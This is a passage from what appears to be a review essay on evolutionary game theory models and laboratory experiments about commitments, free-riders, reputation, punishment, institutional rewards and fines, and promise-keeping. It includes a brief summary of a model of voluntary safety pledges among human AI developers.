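Proposers who pay first lose a on every refused offer, so they earn more than defectors only if more than a/(b − c) of the population, here 25 per cent, accepts agreements. (The earlier figure of 22 per cent assumed that two proposers split the cost.) Free-riders can make up that 25 per cent. Among defectors they earn nothing, as the defectors do, so their numbers can grow by chance until proposing becomes worthwhile. Without free-riders, a few proposers can't move the population away from defection.

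### Free-riders in repeated games

No stable mixtures formed when the same partners played repeatedly, with a 90 per cent chance of another round after each one. This is probably because the arrangement cost is small compared with the gains from an average of ten rounds of cooperation. Multiplying b − c by ten in the formulas gives a free-rider share of only 1 to 3 per cent, small enough to disappear by chance.

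Proposers who paid first also did much better than in the one-shot game, because one payment covered the whole relationship, and they no longer needed free-riders to keep defectors out. Free-riders now did harm by replacing some proposers and helping defectors succeed. Removing them increased cooperation except when proposers paid first and mistakes were common. In that case, the population without free-riders was equally likely to end in full commitment or universal defection.

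Free-riding was most damaging when players could repair a breach with a cheap apology. If the apology cost less than about c, the population filled with players who accepted agreements, defected in every round and apologised each time. In the 2015 apology model, proposers cheated this way, but players who only accept agreements can do the same without paying a. Honest proposers lose money to such partners, so they can't easily return to the population.

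Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues conclude that agreements should admit free-riders only if they are short-term and nobody can tell beforehand who will join.

### What the rare-mutation method misses

Like most of the commitment papers, the one on predictors leaves out lasting mixtures of strategies, but Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues included them. They gave 1 per cent of a population of 1,000 a new strategy, ran the simulation until the proportions settled, and kept any lasting mixture as a starting point for the next invasion. They introduced only one strategy at a time, as happens when mutation is rare, so mixtures can matter even then.

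Population size also affects the result. In Han and colleagues' 2012 model, proposers paid first and still did well when there were no free-riders and agreements cost 0.05. At that cost, they did better than defectors once they made up only about 5 per cent of the population. A small population can reach that share by chance, but a large one rarely does.

Predictors also look less impressive when compared with a mixed population. With b = 4, c = 1 and a = 2, a large population of proposers and free-riders would settle at half each, and 75 per cent of meetings would end in cooperation, about the same as the 74 per cent among predictors. Predictors would still earn more, 1.94 against 1.5, mainly because they pay for fewer agreements.

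### Could defectors learn to hide their intentions?

A more basic objection is that the model assumes a level of accuracy and gives defectors no way to reduce it. A free-rider who managed to look cooperative would earn more, and others would do the same. In the example with a = 2.5 and θ = 0.5, predictors guess correctly 75 per cent of the time. Free-riders would only have to lower that to less than 70 per cent for themselves to make predictors fail the test against them, even if predictors still judged each other as well as before.

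Han and colleagues partly concede this in the earlier version of the model, where they recommend strong commitments when intentions are hard to read, as in climate negotiations and military bluffing. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes software that learns to recognise intentions from past play and can cope when a player changes or abandons an intention. That does not show it can cope when a player disguises one.

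In another respect, the model understates how well predictors could do. Predictors with θ = 0.28 act on some guesses that are right only 28 to 50 per cent of the time, although a random choice between two answers is right half the time. These make up about 31 per cent of the guesses they act on, and predictors would do better to reverse them.

### How well do people predict cooperation?

The most encouraging evidence comes from experiments in which people talked before a game they knew they were about to play. Han and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, in which people who had just met identified defectors at more than twice the rate expected by chance. In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar experiments, combined the results with all the known replications, and confirmed that people can predict each other's choices after a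 brief meeting, even when their partners have an incentive to deceive.

The subjects in the 1993 experiment talked for 30 minutes and could make unenforceable promises to cooperate. They may therefore have been judging whether a promise was sincere, which is a different skill from predicting what someone will do when they have made no promise.

Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, removed this possibility by not announcing the game until after the conversation. Groups of three students chatted for ten minutes, then learned they would play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the others. Afterwards they guessed one another's choices, and other students guessed the choices from video recordings.

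| Who guessed | Correct | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Players, about choices towards themselves | 52.9% | 52.5% |
| Players, about choices between the other two | 54.4% | 56.6% |
| Video viewers who learned of the game afterwards | 55.7% | 51.4% |
| Video viewers who knew of the game beforehand | 51.8% | 50.3% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the third came close. Since 66 per cent of the choices were cooperative, anyone who always guessed cooperation would have been right more often than any of the four groups. In 87 per cent of their guesses, players expected others to make the same choice they had made themselves.

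Manson and colleagues also found signs that some people can hide their intentions. After allowing for players' own choices, they found that players were more likely to expect cooperation from people who scored higher on a measure of psychopathic traits. They point out that any trait that lets defectors signal cooperation as easily as cooperators do should spread. But they also cite a model in which deceivers and sceptical observers keep adapting to each other, which produces frequent cooperation with occasional exploitation.

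In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, Schniter and Shields (2024) asked 422 people online to guess the choices of 94 students in a two-player game. Some saw a two- or three-second video from just before the student chose, while others saw a photograph, only the student's gender, or only an identification number. They recognised 59.8 per cent of the cooperators but only 44.8 per cent of the defectors. Most of their limited success came from general beliefs about how often people cooperate, particularly the correct expectation that women would cooperate more than men. Seeing a photograph or video did not detectably improve guesses beyond knowing the student's gender.

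This accuracy is far too low to replace commitments in the model. A player who never proposes agreements and recognises cooperators and defectors at these rates passes the risk-dominance test only if b is more than about 25 times c. The comparison is rough, because these people were watching strangers instead of playing, and because defecting against a defector in this game paid no more than cooperating.

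The model also assumes that confidence rises with accuracy, but people may put too much trust in weak evidence. In *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* (2012), Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues found that people with trustworthy-looking faces attracted 42 per cent more money from investors who had no other information. When investors also had information about past behaviour, the difference fell to 6 per cent. Past behaviour also helped Schniter and Shields' guessers, who predicted the second round more accurately once they had seen what both players did in the first, whichever of the four kinds of information they had started with.

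## Can reputation enforce agreements without fines?

A record of past behaviour helps others predict what someone will do, and can also change what that person does. Someone who knows that others are watching may keep a promise no court would enforce. Reputation can support cooperation by making punishment profitable for the punisher, because people are less willing to cheat a known punisher. People who break a promise can also lose out, because others then refuse to deal with them.

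### Making punishment pay

*Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders* (Hilbe and Traulsen, 2012) models the first of these effects. A donor can pay c to give a recipient b. The recipient can then pay k to fine the donor f. Some recipients fine donors who refuse to help, some fine donors who help, and others fine everyone or no one. With probability λ, the donor knows the recipient's habit beforehand from an earlier meeting, observation or gossip. Opportunistic donors who know this habit help only recipients who fine refusals and spare helpers.

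Suppose one such punisher appears among opportunists who refuse to help unless they know better. With probability λ the donor knows about the punisher and helps, which is worth b. Otherwise the donor refuses and the punisher pays k. Punishing is profitable in a large population when λb > (1 − λ)k, or

λ > k/(b + k).

With b = 4 and k = 1, donors need to know the recipient's habit only 20 per cent of the time. This threshold doesn't depend on the fine, although the fine must exceed c to deter anyone. Without reputation, a peer punisher needed a fine above k + 2c and still lost money when alone among defectors.

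In a population of 80 with very strong imitation and rare mutation, nobody cooperated when λ was just below the threshold. When λ was just above it, players who cooperated and punished defectors made up the population about 90 per cent of the time.

Reputation also discourages antisocial punishment, which commitments deal with by letting proposers avoid the people who do it. Opportunists have a reason to refuse help to a recipient known for fining cooperators, who then loses b. Second-order free-riders also lose help, because opportunists stop helping anyone they know to be harmless. At λ = 0.3, a recipient who stops punishing in a group of opportunists loses 1.2 per meeting. But opportunists can drift into helping everybody, and punishers can then disappear because recipients no longer lose help by not punishing.

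Retaliation raises how often donors must know the recipient's habit, but it does not remove reputation's effect. Hilbe and Traulsen model guaranteed retaliation by making punishment cost the punisher as much as the target. With both costs at 3 and b = 4, donors must know the recipient's habit at least 43 per cent of the time under the formula. They also find that this threshold rises with group size.

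However, people may not always want to be known as punishers. Hilbe and Traulsen cite a 2011 experiment by Rockenbach and Milinski in which people hid severe punishment from those who might choose them as partners. A harsh reputation protects someone when others have to deal with them, but it may drive people away when they can choose another partner.

### Refusing help instead of punishing

People can respond to a defector by refusing to help them next time, which reduces their own payoff less than punishing does. This is part of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) compares refusal with punishment.

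In Ohtsuki and colleagues' model, everyone has either a good or a bad reputation, and the whole population agrees on which. A donor can help, refuse to help or punish the recipient. Observers then update the donor's reputation, assigning the wrong one with probability m. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked all 64 rules that judge donors by their action and the recipient's reputation. They found two strategies that could sustain cooperation, each under suitable rules. In both, donors help good recipients, but in one they refuse to help bad recipients and in the other they punish them.

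Refusal is stable when

1 − 2m > c/b,

and punishment is stable when

1 − 2m > (the larger of c and k)/(b + f).

Punishment can therefore persist despite more errors, but each error lowers the average payoff more. On average, a share m of players have an undeserved bad reputation. Refusing to help them gives an average payoff of (1 − m)(b − c), and punishing them subtracts a further m(k + f). The next table applies these formulas to the published example, in which b = 2, c = 1, k = 0.5 and f = 2.

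| Wrong reputations | Average payoff if people refuse to help | If people punish |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 27% | Not stable | 0.06 |
| 30% | Not stable | −0.05 |

Everyone earns zero when all players defect, so punishment gives the best stable outcome only when between 25 and about 29 per cent of reputations are wrong. If the fine rises to 2.5, that range disappears. Heavy fines helped peer punishers resist defectors, but they are a drawback here because they often fall on people with undeserved reputations.

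A population could still be stuck with punishment, since punishment is stable over a wide range of error rates. But when Ohtsuki and colleagues let people move between two groups with different rules, the group with the higher payoff quickly won. This doesn't contradict Hilbe and Traulsen's result, because in their model a recipient could respond to a refusal only with a fine. Punishing can benefit the punisher even where the group would do better with another response.

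### What people do when they can use both

The Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006) describes an experiment in which Rockenbach and Milinski had students in Erfurt play 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of eight. Before each round, players chose between a version with reputation alone and one with both reputation and punishment. In a second experiment, they chose between a version with punishment alone and one with neither punishment nor reputation. Sigmund's *Punish or perish?* explains that reputation came from extra rounds in which players could reward contributors with a donation, or withhold it from free-riders at no cost.

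In both experiments, 70 per cent of players initially chose the version without punishment. In the first experiment, more and more of them then moved to the version with both reputation and punishment. Players in that version used costly punishment two-thirds less than those who had punishment alone, and they contributed more than players in any other version. When they did punish, they punished free-riders more harshly. Since players chose their own version, the high contributions may partly reflect who moved to it. But the moves are evidence that these students did not regard reputation as a complete substitute for punishment.

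Ohtsuki and colleagues wanted an experiment in which people could help, refuse or punish in every round, and predicted that punishment would usually be inefficient. Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009) used a similar design in *Indirect punishment and generosity towards strangers*, where 140 people played 100 rounds with randomly drawn partners. A donor saw the recipient's last three decisions, then could pay 200 francs of experimental money to give the recipient 250, do nothing, or pay 50 to hurt the recipient. Hurting took 250 francs from the recipient in some sessions and was only symbolic in others.

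| | Hurting was symbolic | Hurting took 250 francs |
|---|---|---|
| Donors who helped | 60.0% | 61.2% |
| Donors who hurt the recipient | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| Average earnings of defectors per round | 21.0 | 10.2 |
| Average earnings of those who rewarded helpers | 13.3 | 14.5 |

The threat of real harm did not make people more helpful. Donors hurt defectors far more often than anyone else, which reduced defectors' earnings. As a result, people who rewarded helpers earned more than defectors, though the difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance. The few people who regularly punished were among the lowest earners.

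These results fit Ohtsuki and colleagues' prediction about efficiency. At the average rates of helping and hurting, each pair gained about 29 francs a round when hurting was symbolic and about 20 when it did harm. But rare punishment left helpers earning more than defectors, so it could support cooperation for longer than the experiment lasted, if someone remained willing to pay for it.

Groups can also use reputation to decide whom to admit. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) let people in a public goods experiment pass on information about former group members to those members' next partners. People gossiped readily, and the recipients used the gossip to exclude selfish players. After being excluded, these players contributed about as much as everyone else. Unlike the excluders in most evolutionary models, these groups could exclude someone for behavior in an earlier group, before that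 person had benefited from their contributions.

### Judging only people who made an agreement

Indirect reciprocity is vulnerable to disagreement when people form their own opinions of each other. Suppose Anna refuses to help Ben because she has seen him cheat. Carl missed the cheating and thinks well of Ben, so he thinks badly of Anna. If Carl then refuses to help Anna, someone who trusts her may think badly of him. One disagreement can spread through a population this way, even though everyone is trying to apply the same rule.

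In *Words are not Wind*, Krellner and Han avoid this problem by having observers judge only players who have made an agreement. Before a prisoner's dilemma, each player says whether they are willing to commit. If both are, they publicly agree to cooperate and each pays *a*. Observers then think well of a player who cooperates and badly of one who defects. If either player is unwilling, there is no agreement, and observers ignore whatever the two do next.

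Anna can now decline an agreement with Ben without risking her reputation. Carl doesn't have to share her opinion of Ben, because he only needs to know that they had no agreement. This is also why an agreement requires both players' consent. If observers judged people for turning down an offer, a known cheat could damage others' reputations by making offers to them.

Players in the model may commit always, never or only with people they trust, and they may cooperate always, never or only under an agreement, which makes nine strategies. The most successful strategy is to commit only with trusted partners, keep those agreements and otherwise defect. Players who use it are called selective committers here.

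Each observer independently misreads a player's action with probability ε, so about a share ε of observers trust a fake committer and about a share 1 − ε trust someone who keeps agreements. With no compensation or fines, and with b = 5.5, c = 1, a = 1 and ε = 1 per cent, two selective committers earn about 3.43 each per meeting. A fake committer earns only about 0.045 from a selective committer, because the two hardly ever reach an agreement.

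Krellner and Han simulated a population of 100 that began with no commitment or cooperation. With 1 per cent mutation, cooperation usually rose above 70 per cent wherever b − c exceeded a, meaning that an agreement was worth its cost to each player. Without errors, cooperation was close to 90 per cent. Unlike most of the commitment models, these simulations include mixed populations. The main results use an imitation strength of 1, ten times the value in Han and colleagues' 2013 illustration. Cooperation fell when imitation was weaker or mutation rarer.

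Surprisingly, cooperation also declined when b became very large compared with the cost of an agreement. Selective committers sometimes distrust honest partners by mistake, and they lose more from each missed agreement when cooperation is more valuable. Players who commit with everybody avoid that loss and become more common, but fake committers can then exploit them. Krellner and Han suggest that spending more on agreements, for instance on an extravagant wedding, could be useful, although players in their model can't choose how much to spend.

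### What reputation requires

The prospect of losing a reputation deters people from cheating only if they will need it later. With b = 2, c = 1 and a = 0.25, someone who breaks an agreement saves 1 and then misses a gain of 0.75 each time a partner refuses a new agreement. Two refusals make cheating unprofitable, but a person about to leave town may never face them.

Reputation also depends on somebody seeing what happened. Krellner and Han assume that everyone observes every action and that nobody is mistaken about whether an agreement existed. The second assumption matters because if some observers wrongly believe that Anna had agreed to cooperate with Ben, her refusal looks to them like a broken promise, and observers disagree about her again. A public ceremony or a signed document makes that mistake less likely than a casual promise between two people does.

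Even small error rates prevent some agreements between honest people. Two selective committers make an agreement only if they trust each other, which happens with probability (1 − ε)². At an error rate of 1 per cent they miss about 2 per cent of their agreements, and at 5 per cent they miss about 10 per cent. In rare cases nobody trusts a player any more. That player can then never make another agreement or earn back trust, unless some people commit with everyone. Giving credit for cooperation outside agreements might solve this, but Krellner and Han haven't tested it.

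Reports also have to be honest. When Ohtsuki and colleagues gave each person a private list of reputations, individual errors could destroy cooperation. Gossip restored it if people sampled one another's opinions often enough for their lists to agree, but gossip could also spread a lie. Krellner and Han point out that fake committers would have a motive to smear honest players, who might then have so few other partners that they depend on the fakes.

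With joint commitments, observers no longer have to agree about who deserves help, but they still have to agree about what the two people promised and what counts as breaking that promise. This is easy in a game with two moves and harder when the promise is something like being a good colleague.

### Visible commitments can also be threats

In *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, Akdeniz and van Veelen use "commitment" more broadly, to mean a disposition to do something that will be against one's interest when the time comes. Such a disposition can evolve because of its effect on other people. If they can't detect it, the committed person acts against their own interest and gets nothing in return. In this account, reputation is a way of making commitment visible.

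Their trust game shows how both players can benefit from commitment. One player can keep 3 euros or send them to a second player, who receives 6 and decides how much to return. A selfish second player would return nothing, so the first keeps the money. If the second player is visibly committed to returning 4, the first sends the money and ends up with 4 instead of 3, while the second gets 2 instead of nothing.

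In the ultimatum game, however, the same mechanism only moves money from one person to another. A proposer offers a split of 4 euros, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects it. A responder known to reject anything below 2 will be offered 2, while one who would accept anything can expect at most 1. Akdeniz and van Veelen extend the point to a mafia boss who destroys businesses that don't pay enough protection money. Businesses pay a boss who is known to carry out such threats, even though the threats reduce total wealth.

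Experiments support the claim that people behave differently when others can see their choices. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite a study by Fehr and Fischbacher in which responders held out for larger offers when later proposers could see what they had accepted, so some of them were exaggerating how tough they were. Responders also rejected low offers when nobody could see their record, which suggests that part of the toughness was real. The evidence that people can recognise commitment without a record is weaker. In one study, people did better than chance at guessing from photographs who had rejected an unfair offer, but Schniter and Shields found that photographs did not help people predict cooperation.

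If some people can fake commitment, real commitment never becomes stable in a population. Fakes spread when most people are truly committed, and once fakes are common, others stop believing the signal. But a population without any commitment isn't stable either, because someone who could show commitment convincingly would do better. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect a permanent contest among the committed, the fakes and those trying to tell them apart.

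Their argument weakens the view that commitment mainly supports cooperation. Agreements look benign in the models partly because the modellers let players commit only to cooperating. Hilbe and Traulsen's punishers look benign for a similar reason: a donor can satisfy them only by helping, which gives the recipient more than the donor loses. If the donor could only hand over money, the same punishers could use their reputation to extort it.

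Consent limits the damage somewhat, because a player can decline a joint commitment and be no worse off than before. The target of a threat has no such choice. In an experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson that Akdeniz and van Veelen describe, threats to reject low offers encouraged investment, but promises by the other side encouraged it more. However, consent protects only the people who are asked. For example, two firms that keep a promise to fix prices are cooperating at their customers' expense.

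## Should an institution reward joining, reward compliance or punish breach?

A private agreement needs someone to arrange it and someone to collect compensation if a party breaks it. When an institution does both jobs and charges everyone who joins, commitment free-riders can no longer leave the cost to others. But the institution still has to raise money for its incentives and choose which behaviour to reward or punish.

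### One budget, three uses

*Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* models this choice in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to join an agreement to cooperate. If both join, they split its cost, a. If either refuses, they play the game without an agreement. A strategy specifies whether a player joins, how they act with an agreement and how they act without one. Han includes all eight possible strategies.

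The institution has a budget of u per player. It pays a share φ of this to each player willing to join, even if the partner refuses. It uses the rest, (1 − φ)u, either to reward each player who keeps an agreement or to fine each player who breaks one. Every unit it spends on a player changes that player's payoff by one unit.

The most successful cooperative players join, keep the agreement and otherwise defect. They pass the risk-dominance test against fake committers when

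(1 − φ)u > c,

whether the institution uses rewards or fines. The cost a has no effect here because both players pay it. Against defectors who refuse to join, the limits are

a < 2(b − c + (1 + φ)u) with rewards, and

a < 2(b − c + 2φu) with fines.

The next table applies these conditions to b = 2, c = 1 and u = 2.

| Share spent on joining (φ) | Reward or fine for compliance (must exceed 1) | Limit on a with rewards | Limit on a with fines |
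|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 1.1 | 7.8 | 5.6 |

Paying people to join helps a scheme based on fines more than one based on rewards, because fines don't affect players who refuse to join, while rewards already give them a reason to join. Under a reward scheme, players who keep their agreements already receive that money, so paying it for joining instead benefits them only when a partner refuses to join.

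The simulations follow the same pattern. For the same budget, rewards produced more cooperation than fines except when both the budget and the joining cost were about 0.5 or less. With a budget of 2, paying people to join increased cooperation at every joining cost Han tried. With a budget of 1, it helped only when joining was fairly expensive. The best share of the budget to spend on these payments rose with the joining cost. Above that share, fake committers soon took over because too little money was left to enforce compliance.

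### Where the reward money comes from

When everyone keeps their agreements, an institution that rewards compliance pays u to every player in every game, while one with the same budget for fines spends nothing on them. With u = 2 and a = 0.5, the rewarding institution collects 0.5 from each pair and pays out 4. The shortfall of 3.5 is more than the 2 that the pair gains by cooperating. Han acknowledges that rewards may become expensive when compliance is common, but the model doesn't require the institution to balance its accounts.

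If the joining cost, a, pays for lawyers and paperwork, rewards can sustain agreements that aren't worth making. Any agreement that costs more than 2 leaves the pair and the institution worse off in total. Fines alone can sustain agreements only up to that same limit of 2. Rewards raise the limit to 6 only because outside money covers the loss.

The joining payment could instead fund the rewards. If a = 2u, each player pays u to join and gets u back after cooperating, so the payment is a refundable deposit. It passes both tests whenever u exceeds c, without any outside money. Rewarding compliance and punishing breach are then equivalent, since a player who defects loses the deposit.

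### Do the results hold among neighbours?

*Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* models 10,000 players on a grid in overlapping groups of five. Joining is free, and an agreement takes effect when enough members join. The institution then divides either a fixed sum among the members who keep the agreement or a fixed total fine among those who break it.

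With rewards, the number of members required for an agreement made little difference to whether cooperation survived. Fines didn't help when only one member was required, and they produced the most cooperation when four or five were. With four required, fines did better than rewards. When few members are required, defectors can refuse to join, avoid the fine and still benefit from an agreement among the others, but when everyone must join, a single refusal cancels the agreement.

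On the grid, rewards therefore have an advantage only when refusing is easy and doesn't stop the agreement. The grid model doesn't test whether paying people to join would help.

With a threshold of five, a little cooperation survived even at a multiplier of 1.1, which normally makes cooperation very difficult. Fake committers displaced honest ones. Defectors who refused to join then displaced the fake committers, who were fined, and honest committers displaced those defectors.

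### What if people can sign and then leave?

*Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* adds an option to leave the game, whether or not the players have an agreement. If either player leaves, both receive an exit payoff that is higher than the payoff for mutual defection but lower than that for mutual cooperation. Each player who enters an agreement pays the full cost a.

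Without incentives, this right encouraged people to join but not to cooperate, and cooperation fell almost to zero once joining cost anything.

Song and Han then compare two rules for paying a reward u. The strict rule rewards only committed players who cooperate. The flexible rule rewards any committed player who doesn't defect, including those who leave. With an exit payoff of 0.9, a reward of 0.5 and a joining cost of 0.1, a committed player earns:

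| What happens after both join | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| The player leaves | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| The player defects against a cooperator | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Both defect | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Under the flexible rule, a player can join, then leave and still collect the reward. This earns almost as much as mutual cooperation and carries no risk of meeting a defector. As the exit payoff rose, more players did this and fewer cooperated. The strict rule produced more cooperation and fewer exits. When the exit payoff was only 0.1, a reward of about 0.75 was enough to replace widespread defection with cooperation under either rule.

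But the flexible rule often gave the population a higher total payoff when the exit payoff was high. With rewards of 0.5 or less, it did so over a wide range of exit payoffs. Cooperation risk-dominates fake commitment only if u exceeds c, so a small reward isn't enough, but leaving risk-dominates fake commitment at any positive exit payoff. Two players who leave with 0.9 each are only slightly worse off than if they had cooperated. When Song and Han doubled the joining cost to 0.2, the strict rule gave the higher total payoff over a wider range.

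### Why small penalties can work when people may stay out

The option to stay out is more useful if everyone who plays faces the same penalties. *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* (Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues, 2012) models a public goods game with an entry fee. An institution sets a total penalty of I per participant and divides it among the defectors. Each contribution benefits only the other players, so a defector saves the full contribution c.

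In a group of five, a lone defector loses 5I, but five defectors lose only I each. The penalty therefore deters a lone defector if I exceeds c/n, which is 0.2 when c = 1. If everyone is defecting, a player gains by switching to cooperation only if I exceeds c, which is 1. When everyone has to play, any I between these two values leads the population to either full cooperation or full defection, depending on where it started.

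When people can stay out, any I above 0.2 eventually leads to full cooperation from any starting point. Much as it did for peer punishers, the option to stay out gives cooperators a new start whenever people abandon groups of defectors. This cycle may repeat several times until cooperators are common enough that any defector faces most of the penalty alone.

This freedom helps rewards less. If the institution divides a reward of I per participant among the cooperators, a lone cooperator in a group of five receives 5I, but each of five cooperators receives only I. The reward per cooperator is therefore largest when cooperation is rare, which is also when staying out would help. Full cooperation still requires I above 1.

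If players have to fund the institution, small penalties also leave them with more. With a multiplier of 3 and a basic entry fee of 0.5, full cooperation earns each player 1.3 when the institution costs 0.2 per person, and 0.5 when it costs 1.

Sasaki and colleagues favour penalties while Han favours rewards, mainly because refusing to join has different consequences in their models. People who stay out gain nothing from the game in Sasaki and colleagues' model, but in Han's they still play and can defect without being fined. A fishery that can keep out unlicensed boats may therefore need only small fines, while one that can't may have to pay people to join.

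### When people should make different choices

Players in a coordination game may have several good outcomes and disagree about which is best. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) models two firms that each choose a high-profit or a low-profit technology. In one example, if the firms choose differently, the one with the high-profit technology earns 5 and the other earns 1, but if both choose the high-profit technology, each earns only 2. The firms agree to choose differently, and the one with the high-profit technology compensates the other so that both earn the same.

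Choosing differently raises the pair's total from 4 to 6, so the agreement is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2. Agreeing on how to divide the gain is harder than securing compliance, because the firms have little reason to break the agreement once the division is fair. If competition is weak enough for two high-profit firms to earn 3.2 each, their total is 6.4, and an agreement to choose differently makes them worse off.

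*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) adds the same choice between paying for joining and paying for compliance. When the institution spent its whole budget on compliance, rewards generally produced more coordination than fines, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The best split of the budget depended on how much the high-profit technology earned. When it earned 5, shifting money towards joining reduced coordination under rewards and barely helped under fines. When it earned 2, fines worked best with about 60 per cent of the budget spent on joining, while rewards worked well until that share passed about 90 per cent.

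In the first game, fines combined with payments for joining typically did better than rewards, by up to 7.5 percentage points, although the paper's abstract describes rewards as consistently better. So Han's advice to pay people to join doesn't apply to every coordination game.

The best choice can also be uncertain. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between AI developers, who can take safety precautions or skip them to work faster. A developer who wins by skipping them may lose everything in a disaster. If skipping precautions makes work 1.5 times as fast, developers do better collectively by skipping them when the risk of disaster is below about 33 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads. Above 78 per cent, safe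 development spreads without help. In the proposed scheme, developers may pledge to be safe, and the other developer or an institution penalises only those who break a pledge, by slowing them down. This works better than penalising all unsafe development when the risk is low and penalties are strong, because universal penalties would suppress fast work that benefits the developers. It also works better across much of the middle range when penalties are weak, partly because developers who pledge still skip precautions when competing against those who refuse. A regulator doesn't need to know the risk in advance to use the scheme. However, the model counts only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster would also harm other people, unsafe development would be worth preventing at lower risks too.

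### Can more cooperation leave people worse off?

An institution that aims for the most cooperation may spend more than the extra cooperation is worth. In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han and colleagues subtract the institution's spending from the players' total payoff. Their model has only cooperators and defectors, who make no prior agreements, and it sets b = 2 and c = 1. Rewarding cooperators and fining defectors by the same amount produce the same level of cooperation, because both change the payoff difference between the two groups equally. But rewards give a positive total payoff over a much wider range of costs.

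If each unit the institution spends raises a cooperator's payoff by only 0.7, a reward of 1.2 costs 1.71. The 0.51 lost is about half of the 1 that each player gains from full cooperation. With a reward of 2.33, the loss equals the entire gain. The total payoff was highest at a reward of about 1.2, even though only about half the population cooperated at that level.

Fines gave a positive total only when each unit spent on them took more than 2 units from a defector. When each unit took 3, the best fine was about 1.6, with about 80 per cent cooperation. Larger fines increased cooperation further but cost more each time someone defected.

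Han and colleagues also find that when each unit spent gives a cooperator more than one unit, the largest possible reward is best for total payoff. This is weak evidence that rewards increase cooperation, because such rewards would raise the total even if nobody changed their behaviour. When a reward only transfers money, as in Han's commitment model, its size doesn't affect the total directly. The total then depends on how much cooperation the reward produces and how much players spend on making agreements. Song and Han find that high joining costs could make the total negative even when most players cooperated.

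## What have experiments with promises, agreements and deposits found?

In the commitment models, a promise that nobody enforces is worthless because breaking it carries no penalty. Laboratory subjects keep many such promises anyway. They worry more about committing themselves to contribute while others remain free not to. This worry helps explain how they respond to pledges, deposits and votes on fines.

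### Promises that nobody enforces

People cooperate much more when they can talk. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates of the effect and found that it averaged 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person in a group that can talk is more cooperative than about 84 per cent of people in groups that can't. Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (1.21) than written messages (0.46). Balliet also found that talking helped more in larger groups, and that talking before a repeated game or during it made no significant difference to the size of the effect.

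In a discussion, people can explain the game or shame each other as well as make promises. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, limited communication to a single written message between strangers. They paired students in a one-shot trust game. Player A could choose a safe option that paid both players $5, or trust player B. If A chose to trust, B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and have a die rolled, which gave A a five-in-six chance of $12 and otherwise nothing. If A received nothing, A therefore couldn't be sure that B had taken the $14.

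In some sessions, B could write to A before either of them chose. Other sessions raised the safe payment to $7, which made trusting B less attractive.

| | No messages | Messages from B |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted B, safe option $5 | 56% | 74% |
| B cooperated, safe option $5 | 44% | 67% |
| A trusted B, safe option $7 | 23% | 47% |
| B cooperated, safe option $7 | 25% | 49% |

Messages from A to B had no significant effect, so it mattered that the writer was B, the player who could cheat. Of the Bs who promised to cooperate, 79 per cent did, compared with 33 per cent of those who could have promised but didn't. Part of that gap must come from Bs who already meant to cooperate and said so, but this can't explain why cooperation was higher in sessions with messages from B than in those without messages.

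B gained $4 by breaking a promise, and about one in five of the Bs who made one did so. In the models' terms, these people were fake committers, and the rest behaved as if breaking a promise carried a penalty of more than $4. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the penalty to guilt about disappointing someone. Consistent with this, the Bs who cooperated believed more strongly than the other Bs that A had expected them to. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, ran an experiment to separate this guilt from a preference for keeping one's word, and found that other people's expectations couldn't account for the effect of promises.

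*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the trust game under a double-blind procedure, meant to rule out concern about what an outside observer might think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones, so the motive for keeping promises seems to be internal.

The wording of a promise matters too. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let players send either a ready-made promise or nothing, and behaviour was much the same as when nobody could send a message. Agreements in the evolutionary models are closer to these ready-made promises than to personal ones, because players can only accept or refuse. The models may therefore be roughly right that unenforced agreements have little effect, even though people often keep promises they have written themselves.

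### Pledges that players can't take back

A binding pledge prevents the person who makes it from cheating, but doesn't protect that person from cheating by others. *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, 2001) describes a 1994 experiment by Chen and Komorita that tested how much this matters. Players pledged part of their money before a public goods game. Contributions came to 36 per cent of what players had when a pledge bound only the person who made it, and up to 73 per cent when it bound the whole group to the same amount.

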